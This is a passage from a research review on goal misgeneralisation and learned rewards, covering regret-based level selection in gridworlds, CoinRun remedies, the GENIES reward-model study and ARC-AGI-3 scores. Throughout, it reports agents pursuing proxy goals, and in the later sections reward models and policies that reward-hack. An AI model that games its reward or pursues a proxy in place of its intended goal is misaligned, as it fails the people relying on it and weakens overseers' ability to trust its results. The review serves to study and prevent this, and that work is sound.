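The proof constructs such a policy. On every level, the policy does whatever is best for the proxy, and on distinguishing levels it does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

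Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the best policy has an average return of 0.90, and training stops once a policy's average is within 0.02 of that. A policy that always pursues the proxy matches the best policy on the other 99% of levels. Even if it loses a full point on each distinguishing level, it averages 0.89, which is above the 0.88 needed for training to stop. If 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.5 on each, its average return there will be more than 0.45 below the best.

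A policy with the wrong goal can still pass when the share of distinguishing levels, α, is above the tolerance ε. If the policy loses L on average on those levels, its average training loss is αL, so it passes whenever α ≤ ε/L. For example, if 5% of levels are distinguishing and the policy loses an average of 0.3 on them, its training loss is 0.015, which is within a tolerance of 0.02.

The theorem shows that a proxy-seeking policy can pass, but not that training will find one. In CoinRun, the standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested took about 59% of displaced coins without having trained on any. If random coins appear in 2% of training levels, such an agent would lose at most about 0.02 × 0.41 = 0.008 of the maximum return by ignoring them. Yet a 2% share greatly improved the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. What an agent learns depends not only on the reward at stake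 but also on its network and training algorithm, which the theorem leaves out by design.

### Minimising the largest regret

Ordinary training maximises the average return on a fixed mixture of levels, so rare levels have little influence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax expected regret instead. A program called the adversary searches for the mixture of levels that gives the current policy the highest regret. Training then adjusts the policy to make that regret as low as possible.

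The regret of π on a mixture is G(π, Λ) = V*(Λ) − V(π, Λ). Theorem 2 covers any policy whose highest regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve:

max_Λ G(π, Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G(π′, Λ) + ε

Every such policy satisfies

V(π, deployment) ≥ V*(deployment) − ε

The policy can observe which level it is playing, so a single policy could play every level perfectly and have zero regret on any mixture. The lowest achievable maximum regret is therefore 0, and π has a regret of at most ε on its worst mixture. Its regret on the deployment mixture can be no higher than that, so it is also at most ε.

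In the numerical example, the adversary would select only distinguishing levels, however rare they were in the original training mixture. On those levels, the proxy-seeking policy has a regret of more than 0.5, far above the tolerance of 0.02. The paper also proves the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every possible mixture must meet this minimax condition.

The guarantee assumes an adversary that always finds the worst mixture. If the adversary only finds a mixture within η of the worst, the bound on the shortfall grows to ε + η.

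The guarantee also weakens when the policy can't see the whole level. Suppose some levels have two identical doors with 1 point behind one of them, and the agent can open only one. If the point is equally likely to be behind either door, no policy can get its average regret below 0.5. Once the policy's regret on all other levels is below 0.5, reducing it further doesn't improve the objective, so the policy could still pursue a proxy goal that gives it a regret of 0.4 on those levels. This matters in CoinRun, where part of the level is off the screen.

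An adversary that looked for low return instead of high regret would not work, because it would choose levels that nobody can solve. The researchers tried this in Cheese in the Corner. With most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels the adversary chose had the cheese walled off from the mouse, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary levels. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Using regret avoids this problem because the best possible return on an unsolvable level is 0, so its regret is also 0.

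### How the methods choose levels

The experiments compared ordinary training with two existing methods that approximate minimax regret. All three updated the policy with PPO and used the same number of steps for those updates.

Domain randomisation, the ordinary method, generates a new batch of levels from the fixed mixture before each update. The policy plays these levels, and PPO trains it on the results. The researchers ran 256 games in parallel. If each game gets one new level per update and 0.1% of levels are distinguishing, a distinguishing level appears in about one update in four.

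Robust prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates between two steps:

1. The program generates new levels from the same mixture, lets the policy play them, and estimates the regret on each. Levels with high regret replace those with lower regret in the store. The policy does not train on this play.
2. The program picks levels from the store, favouring those with high regret. The policy plays them and trains on the result, and the program updates their regret estimates.

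If the agent runs to the corner on a distinguishing level, the method can therefore repeat that level many times, until the agent learns to take the cheese and the regret falls. But it can only repeat levels that the generator has already produced.

ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a step after each round of replay. It makes slightly changed copies of the levels just played, estimates the regret on the copies, and stores those with high regret. In the main experiments, each copy received 12 small random edits, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. These edits could produce many distinguishing levels from one, but they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

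Both methods require the regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the current policy's average return. The researchers compared two ways of estimating the regret. The exact estimator uses a program to solve each level. In the cheese games, the program finds the shortest path to the cheese, and if the path has d steps, the best discounted return is γ^(d−1). In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The sampled estimator doesn't need a program because it replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level.

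The sampled estimator can miss regret on levels where the agent pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and the agent always goes to the corner instead. With γ = 0.999, the best return is 0.999^19 = 0.98, so the exact regret is 0.98. But the agent has never reached the cheese, so its highest recorded return is 0 and the sampled regret is also 0. If it reaches the cheese by accident in one attempt out of ten, the sampled regret is about 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. The method therefore depends on the agent sometimes reaching the cheese by accident.

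### Results by game

The regret-based methods generally worked with fewer distinguishing levels than ordinary training needed.

| Game | Share needed by ordinary training | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Most did better than ordinary training at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL with exact regret worked at every share above zero; ACCEL with sampled regret did worse than ordinary training |

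ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust combination. It avoided the proxy in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, including 1 in 100,000. Prioritised replay with sampled regret was the least robust overall. In most cases, the adversary selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mixture, as the theory predicts.

Keys and Chests with sampled regret was the exception. The agent can open at most three chests on either kind of level, because it runs out of keys on one and of chests on the other. With 10 chests in the maze, it sometimes opens three by chance, so the program records a high maximum return. With only 3 chests, this seldom happens, so the recorded maximum stays too low and the distinguishing levels appear to have little regret. ACCEL does worse than prioritised replay here, apparently because its extra freedom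 to edit levels makes the bad estimates more harmful.

The main version of ACCEL could not create distinguishing levels when the original mixture contained none. Another version, whose edits could move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests, filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the generator produced none, with either estimator. Edits can therefore supply the missing variety, but only if they are allowed to change the relevant feature.

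In Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one policy from each version of the training on 122 levels with the same walls but different cheese positions. Some policies that did well on most of these levels still missed the cheese when it was in particular places, and an average over random levels could hide these failures.

In the cheese games, a training run with the regret-based methods took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 minutes for ordinary training, because the program has to play extra levels to estimate regret. A larger practical obstacle is that the exact estimator needs a program that can solve every level, and few games come with one. The experiments also used maps of the whole level rather than game images, so they don't show whether the methods would work as well in CoinRun.

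### When the reward is learned

These methods assume that the experimenter can generate or reach levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy before deployment, though nobody has to know in advance which levels these are or what the proxy is. They also assume that the reward favours the true goal on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

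A learned reward is especially likely to break the second assumption. Suppose a reward model trained only on ordinary levels of Cheese in the Corner gives 1 point for reaching the corner and nothing for the cheese. On a distinguishing level, a policy that goes to the corner has almost no regret under this model, so the adversary does not select the level. A policy that goes to the cheese instead has high regret, and training will push it towards the corner. Theorem 2 still holds, but its guarantee applies to the goal in the reward model.

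Random errors in the reward model could cause problems too. If the model overrates some odd behaviour on a few levels, any policy that doesn't exploit the error will appear to have high regret there. The adversary would then select those levels repeatedly and could teach the policy to hack the reward. This is a prediction from how the method works, since no experiment described here combines a learned reward with regret-based selection.

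The obvious precaution is to collect preferences on distinguishing levels as well. Nait El Barj and Sautory did this in their Maze experiment, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They first showed it recordings of the trained agent and asked how the training might fail. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location, so they collected its preferences on mazes with the cheese in any position.

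When the reward model fitted to these preferences predicted a clear preference on held-out pairs, GPT-4 Turbo had the same preference at least 95% of the time. But the reward model predicted only about half of GPT-4 Turbo's clear preferences and tended to predict ties for the rest.

The policy still trained only on mazes with the cheese in its usual region. The improvement was largest with a region of size 4. With a region of size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, the learned reward did not help. Even a perfect reward model would have had little to correct there, because going to the corner and going to the cheese were the same behaviour on every level the policy trained on. Levels that distinguish the two goals therefore have to appear in both the preference data and the policy's own training.

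### Adapting on new levels without a reward

Sometimes the new levels are available without their reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested a method for this case, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), in CoinRun. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels with the true reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any reward, moving mostly to the right and saving images from the first 50 steps.

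ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from the ordinary levels. It produced two reward functions that both fitted the original training data but disagreed about the new images. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded taking the coin. A person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each and chose the function that rewarded taking the coin. The agent then trained with that function for 100,000 steps on the new kind of level.

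On 50,000 test levels, the ACE agent took the coin in 71.70%, compared with about 59% for the standard agent. A version without the human choice, which maximised the average of the two reward functions, reached 65.42%. By the calculation in the previous section, the standard agent deliberately sought the coin on at most about 8% of levels. The same calculation gives 36% for the ACE agent.

This is encouraging evidence that a system can learn which goals its training left open and ask a person to choose between them. But ACE is proprietary, and the company that owns it ran the test, so outsiders can't easily check how it finds the two reward functions. The experiment also had no agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, which would have shown how much of the remaining 28% was avoidable. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent had practised on levels with displaced coins.

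### Describing the goal in words

Another idea is to tell the agent the goal. Giulio Starace's master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), investigates policies that receive a written description of the task as an extra input. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that the aim is to influence which of several possible goals the agent tends to learn.

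A description helps only if the agent has learned what the words refer to. If a CoinRun agent always receives the instruction "take the coin" on ordinary levels, it can ignore the words or learn that they mean "run to the end". Training would have to include other instructions, such as "touch the wall" on levels where the wall and the coin are apart, or the network would need to have learned the words elsewhere. A fair test would compare the same agent with the correct description, a wrong description and no description, on levels where the coin is not at the end.

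### Asking for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) left the agent's training unchanged and let it ask for help when a situation seemed unfamiliar. Their CoinRun agent trained on ordinary levels, and a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, served as the expert. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the expert chose its next action whenever it asked for help. Rather than penalising the agent for asking, the researchers compared methods for deciding when to ask at equal rates of asking.

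The first methods measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action, for example by checking whether even its most probable action had a low probability. The researchers used play on ordinary levels to set the threshold for asking for help. With each of the five measures, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and no measure was significantly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked when it came to a displaced coin, and asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

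The researchers then used an anomaly detector, a program that scores how much an observation differs from those seen in training. It did only slightly better than the uncertainty measures when applied to the screen image, but clearly better when applied to the signals in the agent's second-to-last layer.

A control experiment undermined both results. An agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as the anomaly detectors and significantly better than the uncertainty measures. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert can steer the agent towards the coin before it is too late. The improvement therefore came from the expert's advice, not from an ability to recognise unfamiliar situations.

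To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on levels with random coins. At each step, a controller chose whether the agent or the expert would act. Both controllers did much better than all the other methods, and better than the expert playing alone. The one that received the screen image called the expert in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and in none without. The one that received the agent's internal signals called the expert more often without a coin in view (13.4% of steps) than with one (6.1%). It mostly called the expert near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

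The researchers conclude that the agent's internal signals don't represent the coin. That would explain why the agent can't detect a misplaced coin, but the evidence is indirect. The signals might contain information about the coin that a controller doesn't use because asking near ledges works well enough. Hilton and colleagues found features that responded to coins in a different CoinRun agent, so the conclusion may not apply to every network.

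Asking for help doesn't correct the goal, since the agent will run past the coin again whenever it doesn't ask. This approach also requires an expert that already pursues the right goal in the new situation. In this experiment, the expert had learned that goal by training on levels with displaced coins.

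## Judging what the results say about harder tasks

Results from generated games can support two kinds of claim about harder tasks. One is that a particular failure can happen, which a single small game can establish. CoinRun agents that run past a moved coin show that training on a correct reward, over enough levels, does not always produce an agent that pursues whatever earns the reward. The game's simplicity strengthens this evidence, because neither a complicated reward nor a lack of practice can explain the failure.

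The other kind of claim is about how often the failure happens or which remedy prevents it. Training more agents in the same game cannot settle such a claim. Suppose an experimenter trains ten agents from different random seeds and all ten pursue the proxy goal. If the true share of such agents were below 74%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. That is strong evidence about this game, but the experimenter has sampled only one game, and probably chose it because the failure seemed likely there. The effectiveness of remedies also varies between games. In the gridworlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels in one cheese game as in the other.

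A rate or a remedy found in one task is more likely to hold in a similar task, so the evidence is easier to judge when sorted by how much the new task differs from the old one.

### Generated levels and human-designed levels

The smallest change is a new level from the same generator. Procgen agents can play new levels about as well as familiar ones if they train on enough levels, sometimes as many as 10,000. The best evidence on how well learned rewards work on new levels comes from the short gridworld tasks of Sestini and colleagues.

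Levels designed by people keep the game's rules and images but have different layouts. Justesen and colleagues tested agents on five such levels in each of four games. The games were Zelda; Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers; Solarfox, where the player moves constantly and collects gems under fire; and Boulderdash, where the player collects gems among falling boulders. The researchers wrote each generator after studying the main components of the human-designed levels.

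Some agents trained only on levels of the highest difficulty. Others began with the easiest levels, and the generator raised the difficulty by 0.01 after each win and lowered it by 0.01 after each loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each game, the table shows whichever method did better on the hardest generated levels after the main training run of 40 or 60 million steps. Scores are averages, given as a share of the maximum.

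| Game | Difficulty in training | Hardest generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | Fixed | 63% | 45% to 76% |
| Zelda | Adjusted | 62% | 12% to 42% |
| Frogs | Adjusted | 57% | 0% |
| Boulderdash | Fixed | 28% | 10% to 20% |

In Solarfox, the agent did about as well on the human-designed levels as on the generated ones, but this result comes from a single trained agent, so it is weaker evidence than the others. In Frogs, agents that won 57% of the hardest generated levels won none of the human-designed ones. Justesen and colleagues conclude that transfer to human-designed levels depends heavily on how the generator works.

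Longer training did not close the gap between generated and human-designed levels. In Zelda, when agents trained at the highest difficulty continued from 60 to 100 million steps, their score on the hardest generated levels rose from 3.56 to 4.38 points, while their average on the five human-designed levels fell from 1.50 to 1.39.

Low scores on human-designed levels can also be hard to interpret. The Zelda agents trained with adjusted difficulty reliably killed and avoided enemies, which earns points, but only sometimes took the key and left through the door. The researchers couldn't tell whether the mazes were too hard or the agents lacked motivation to reach the key and door. Testing the agents on levels where both are easy to reach would help separate these explanations.

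### Games withheld from the entrants

A new game changes the rules as well as the levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2020, a machine learning conference. The organisers added four games (Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone) to Procgen's sixteen and kept them hidden from the entrants.

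However, entrants submitted code without trained networks, and the organisers used it to train agents from scratch on each game, so no trained policy had to play an unfamiliar game. To measure generalisation, the organisers limited each agent's training to 200 levels and 8 million steps, then tested it on 1,000 randomly sampled levels. The hidden games therefore tested whether a learning algorithm worked on games its designers had not seen, not whether skills or goals carried over from one game to another.

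The winning team had an average normalised return of 0.61, compared with 0.20 for the organisers' PPO baseline. This average covers all twenty games, so it does not show how large the advantage was in the four hidden ones. The organisers also counted each team's best result from three runs, which slightly inflates the scores.

A second track removed the limit on training levels, and the order of the teams changed considerably. With unlimited levels, one team came second and another seventh, but with 200 levels they came eighth and second respectively. An algorithm that learns quickly from many levels therefore does not always generalise best from a few.

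The teams also disagreed about what helped. The winners found that randomly shifting the images during training helped more consistently than the other image changes they tried. The runners-up, who used a different base algorithm, found such changes unhelpful and got most of their improvement from penalising large weights and choosing settings carefully. If remedies for poor skill depend this much on the base algorithm, remedies for wrong goals may too.

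Games hidden from the researchers would be a useful test of those remedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built the three gridworlds in which they tested regret-based training, so they knew which proxies to expect. In a stricter test, someone else would choose the games and the proxies after the researchers had finalised their method.

### Three-dimensional worlds

Richer worlds also change what the agent sees and how many skills it needs at once. *Avalon* (2022), by the AI agent developer Imbue, sets twenty kinds of task, all with the same sparse reward structure, in generated three-dimensional worlds. In an undated note added later, Imbue reports that carefully tuned PPO did reasonably well on the basic tasks. Most reinforcement learning algorithms struggled with the complex tasks that combine several skills.

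Because of these results, the company moved towards agents that reason more explicitly. It now concentrates on agents in text-based environments such as code editors and browsers. It expects to add few significant features to Avalon but still considers it useful for basic research.

The experience suggests that success with PPO in simple games is a poor predictor of success in tasks that combine skills. But the company's decision to change research direction does not show that language-based agents would do better in Avalon or learn the intended goal more reliably.

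### How language models differ

Cobbe and colleagues expected many insights from Procgen to apply in more complex settings. Insights about rewards and goals are hardest to extend to language models, because these differ from Procgen agents in ways that could make a given failure more or less common.

A typical Procgen network has fewer than 2 million parameters and starts from random weights, so everything it learns about coins comes from the game. A language model has already learned from a large amount of text before anyone trains it on preferences. It may already represent the intended goal, in which case a few examples could be enough to bring it out. But it may also represent proxies for that goal, such as sounding agreeable, and training may bring out one of those instead. Experiments without pretraining cannot show which effect is stronger.

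In a game, the experimenter can check a reward model or a policy against the true reward. No equivalent measure exists for the quality of an essay or a piece of advice, so the same failure may go unnoticed for much longer in a language model.

In CoinRun, the experimenter knows the likely proxy and can separate it from the coin by editing a few lines of code. A written answer has many features that may correlate with quality, including length, tone and agreement with the reader. Separating one of them from quality in the training data leaves any correlations between the others and quality intact.

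Scripted preferences also leave out the biases of human judges, such as the preference for staying alive that Ibarz and colleagues observed. An experiment with scripted preferences can show that a method works despite random errors, but not that it works with a biased judge.

### Reward models for language

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) compiled 69 pairs of datasets to test directly how reward models for language generalise. For each pair, a reward model learned from one dataset to choose the response that better followed an instruction, then made the same kind of choice on the other. Most experiments used LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters.

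The researchers needed to separate poor generalisation from a lack of ability, as an experimenter does in a game by training a control policy on the true reward. They used a measure called elicitation:

elicitation = S / T

S is the model's accuracy on the new dataset after training on the old one. T is the best accuracy the same model reaches when trained on the new kind of data. For example, after training on Python programming problems, LLaMA-30B chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Its elicitation was 87%, which implies that T was about 97%, so the model achieved most of the accuracy it was capable of on the history questions.

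Many of the pairs involved large but neutral changes like this one, and the models often handled them well. Other pairs tested for a specific mistake. In one, the better responses were the shorter ones in training and the longer ones in testing. This is the textual equivalent of a distinguishing level, because a model that has learned to prefer short answers will choose the worse responses in testing.

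The models did much worse on pairs of this second kind. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, LLaMA-30B preferred responses that disobeyed an instruction if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying it. It also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and it favoured some common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to detect features that usually accompany a good response, rather than to judge whether the response follows the instruction.

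Pretraining seems to have influenced which features these were. The researchers compared each reward model with a simple rule that picks whichever response the original language model considers more probable. LLaMA-30B's choices matched this rule on 70% of the test examples but were correct on only 66%. The rule's accuracy on the training data only weakly predicted how often the reward model later made the same mistakes as the rule (r = 0.2), which gives little support to the explanation that the model learned the rule because it worked in training. The researchers suggest that features common in the pretraining text may be easier for the reward model to learn, but they call their evidence for this weak.

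They then collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark and compared several training methods. Standard fine-tuning averaged 94% accuracy when the training and test data were of the same kind. Across the 15 pairs, it improved on the probability rule by only 4 percentage points of elicitation, out of a possible 48. The best method, which searches for a direction in the model's internal signals that separates good responses from bad ones, improved on the probability rule by 12 points, but it performed at or barely above chance on 6 of the 15 pairs.

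These figures come from LLaMA-30B, which is much weaker than current language models, but they are still good evidence that this failure is not confined to small networks in games. They measure how well reward models choose between two responses and do not show what a policy trained on such a reward would do. Clymer and colleagues point out that average accuracy is not enough to predict the policy's behaviour, because the policy may find and exploit the reward model's worst errors.

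### Which findings recurred

The clearest recurring finding is that a reward model can be accurate on familiar data while relying on a feature that later fails. Tien and colleagues found this in simulated robots, and the GENIES experiments showed it in language. In both cases, this happened because the training comparisons did not separate the intended standard from a feature that correlated with it.

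Larger networks did better on Procgen's ordinary unseen levels, and larger language models did better on the neutral shifts in GENIES. But on the GENIES shifts designed to expose a specific mistake, larger models did no better on average. Greater ability therefore doesn't by itself stop a model from relying on a proxy that fits the training data.

Reward hacking also appeared in language models, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it. Some remedies worked less well there. Updating the reward model limited the damage in Atari, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* found that it did not prevent reward hacking in language models. Ensembles removed the retraining failures in a two-room gridworld but only reduce reward hacking in language models.

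One would expect this pattern if games can show that a failure is possible but not which remedy will work elsewhere. The comparison is loose because the studies differ in their tasks, judges and training methods as well as in the kind of model.

GENIES also measured how well small language models predict the generalisation of a larger one. Across the 69 pairs, the correlation with LLaMA-30B's accuracy was 0.74 for a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.90 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.95 for a 13-billion-parameter model. Experiments on a smaller model of the same kind can therefore be informative. But all these models were within about a factor of ten in size and had similar pretraining. A Procgen network with 1.44 million parameters is about 20,000 times smaller than LLaMA-30B and has no pretraining, so these correlations do not support extrapolating from one to the other.

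### ARC-AGI-3

Since 2026, researchers have also been able to test language models on unfamiliar visual games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

The games come from an in-house studio, not from a level generator. A developer writes a short description of a game for the team to review, then builds a prototype and tests it with colleagues. Ten members of the public then try the game, and it can enter the benchmark only if at least two of them independently complete every level. Automatic tests check whether random play can win a level, and the target is at most 1 success in 10,000 attempts. The first level is exempt because it is a deliberately easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

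The designers avoid words, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys. They also require each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check whether two games are different enough, they consider whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games are probably too similar.

Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practising on the public ones helps little. The foundation adopted this policy after concluding that its earlier benchmarks had become vulnerable to a more general kind of overfitting, in which a developer generates millions of tasks similar to the public ones and trains on those. This works when the public and private tasks resemble each other, and the foundation believes it happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether deliberately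 or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code correctly in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. Any test that draws new levels from a familiar generator has the same weakness.

Scores depend on efficiency as well as success, and later levels count for more. If people typically need h actions for a level and the model needs a, the level's basic score is (h/a)². A model that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%.

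When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best published score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The original version of the foundation's paper compared models with the second-best of ten human players. The April revision compares them with a more typical player, and puts Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and Gemini second with 0.40%. All the models did very badly, and at this level their order evidently depended on the scoring.

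Scores have risen quickly since then. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, compared with a previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model reached 62.7% in September on the standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the standard one lets the model keep only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In one set of runs with this second harness, it used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

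The difference in scores between the two harnesses shows how much a score can depend on how the test is set up. The standard harness is better for comparing models, since all of them play under the same conditions. The other harness gives a better idea of what Astra can do with the tools its developer built for it.

High scores on unfamiliar games may still reflect practice on similar ones. The Decoder also describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved over its predecessor far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data from the same genre, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

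ARC-AGI-3 measures capability. The model doesn't train on preferences during the test, so there is no learned reward to check, and the score measures only whether it wins and how efficiently. A player who misunderstands the goal on an early level will probably fail a later one, so a high score is good evidence that a model can work out a game's goal. But the model is told to win, and the games aren't designed to make winning conflict with a proxy goal from its earlier training. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike the open-ended problems of the real world. The scores do show that current models can act competently in unfamiliar games, which any test of their goals requires.

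### Judging an imagined result

In an invented experiment, a team collects 5,000 scripted preferences from Maze. The cheese is in the top right corner in 95% of the comparisons and elsewhere in the other 5%. The team fits ten reward models to these preferences, freezes them and trains five policies from scratch on each, in new mazes with the cheese anywhere. In further unseen mazes, these policies reach the cheese 92% of the time. Policies trained on the true reward reach it 98% of the time. Policies whose reward models learned from 5,000 comparisons with the cheese always in the corner reach it 38% of the time.

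The result would show that a reward learned from preferences can train new policies to find the cheese in unfamiliar mazes. It would also show that comparisons in which the cheese was elsewhere made a large difference in this game, since nothing else changed. The policies trained on the true reward rule out the possibility that Maze was too difficult.

The team should look at the ten reward models separately before relying on the average. If nine of them produce policies that reach the cheese 98% of the time and the tenth produces policies that reach it 38% of the time, the average is still (9 × 98 + 38) / 10 = 92%. One failed reward model in ten is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, at 95% confidence. The team would have to fit more reward models to narrow this range, because testing the same policies on thousands more mazes would not do so.

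If policies trained on the tenth model run to the corner, the team should check their predicted return. A high predicted return would mean that the reward model favours the corner and the failure is reward hacking. Goal misgeneralisation would be unlikely, because the policies trained with the cheese in all positions and could have learned to seek it if the reward had favoured it.

The result would not show that 5% is enough in another game. To test that, the team could fix the percentage in advance and apply the whole procedure to several games chosen by other people. The result also would not show that the method works against a proxy nobody anticipated. To test that, someone outside the team could add a second misleading cue, such as a floor colour that usually marks the route to the cheese, without telling the team what it is. Repeating the experiment with human judges would show whether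 the method still works despite their biases.

The result would give a team that trains language models a good reason to try something similar. For example, if the better answer in its comparison data is usually longer, the team could add comparisons in which the better answer is shorter. It would then need to test the reward model on new topics where the longer answer is worse, alongside a control model trained directly on such cases. If the reward model passed, the team would still have to train a new policy with it and ask people to judge that policy's answers.
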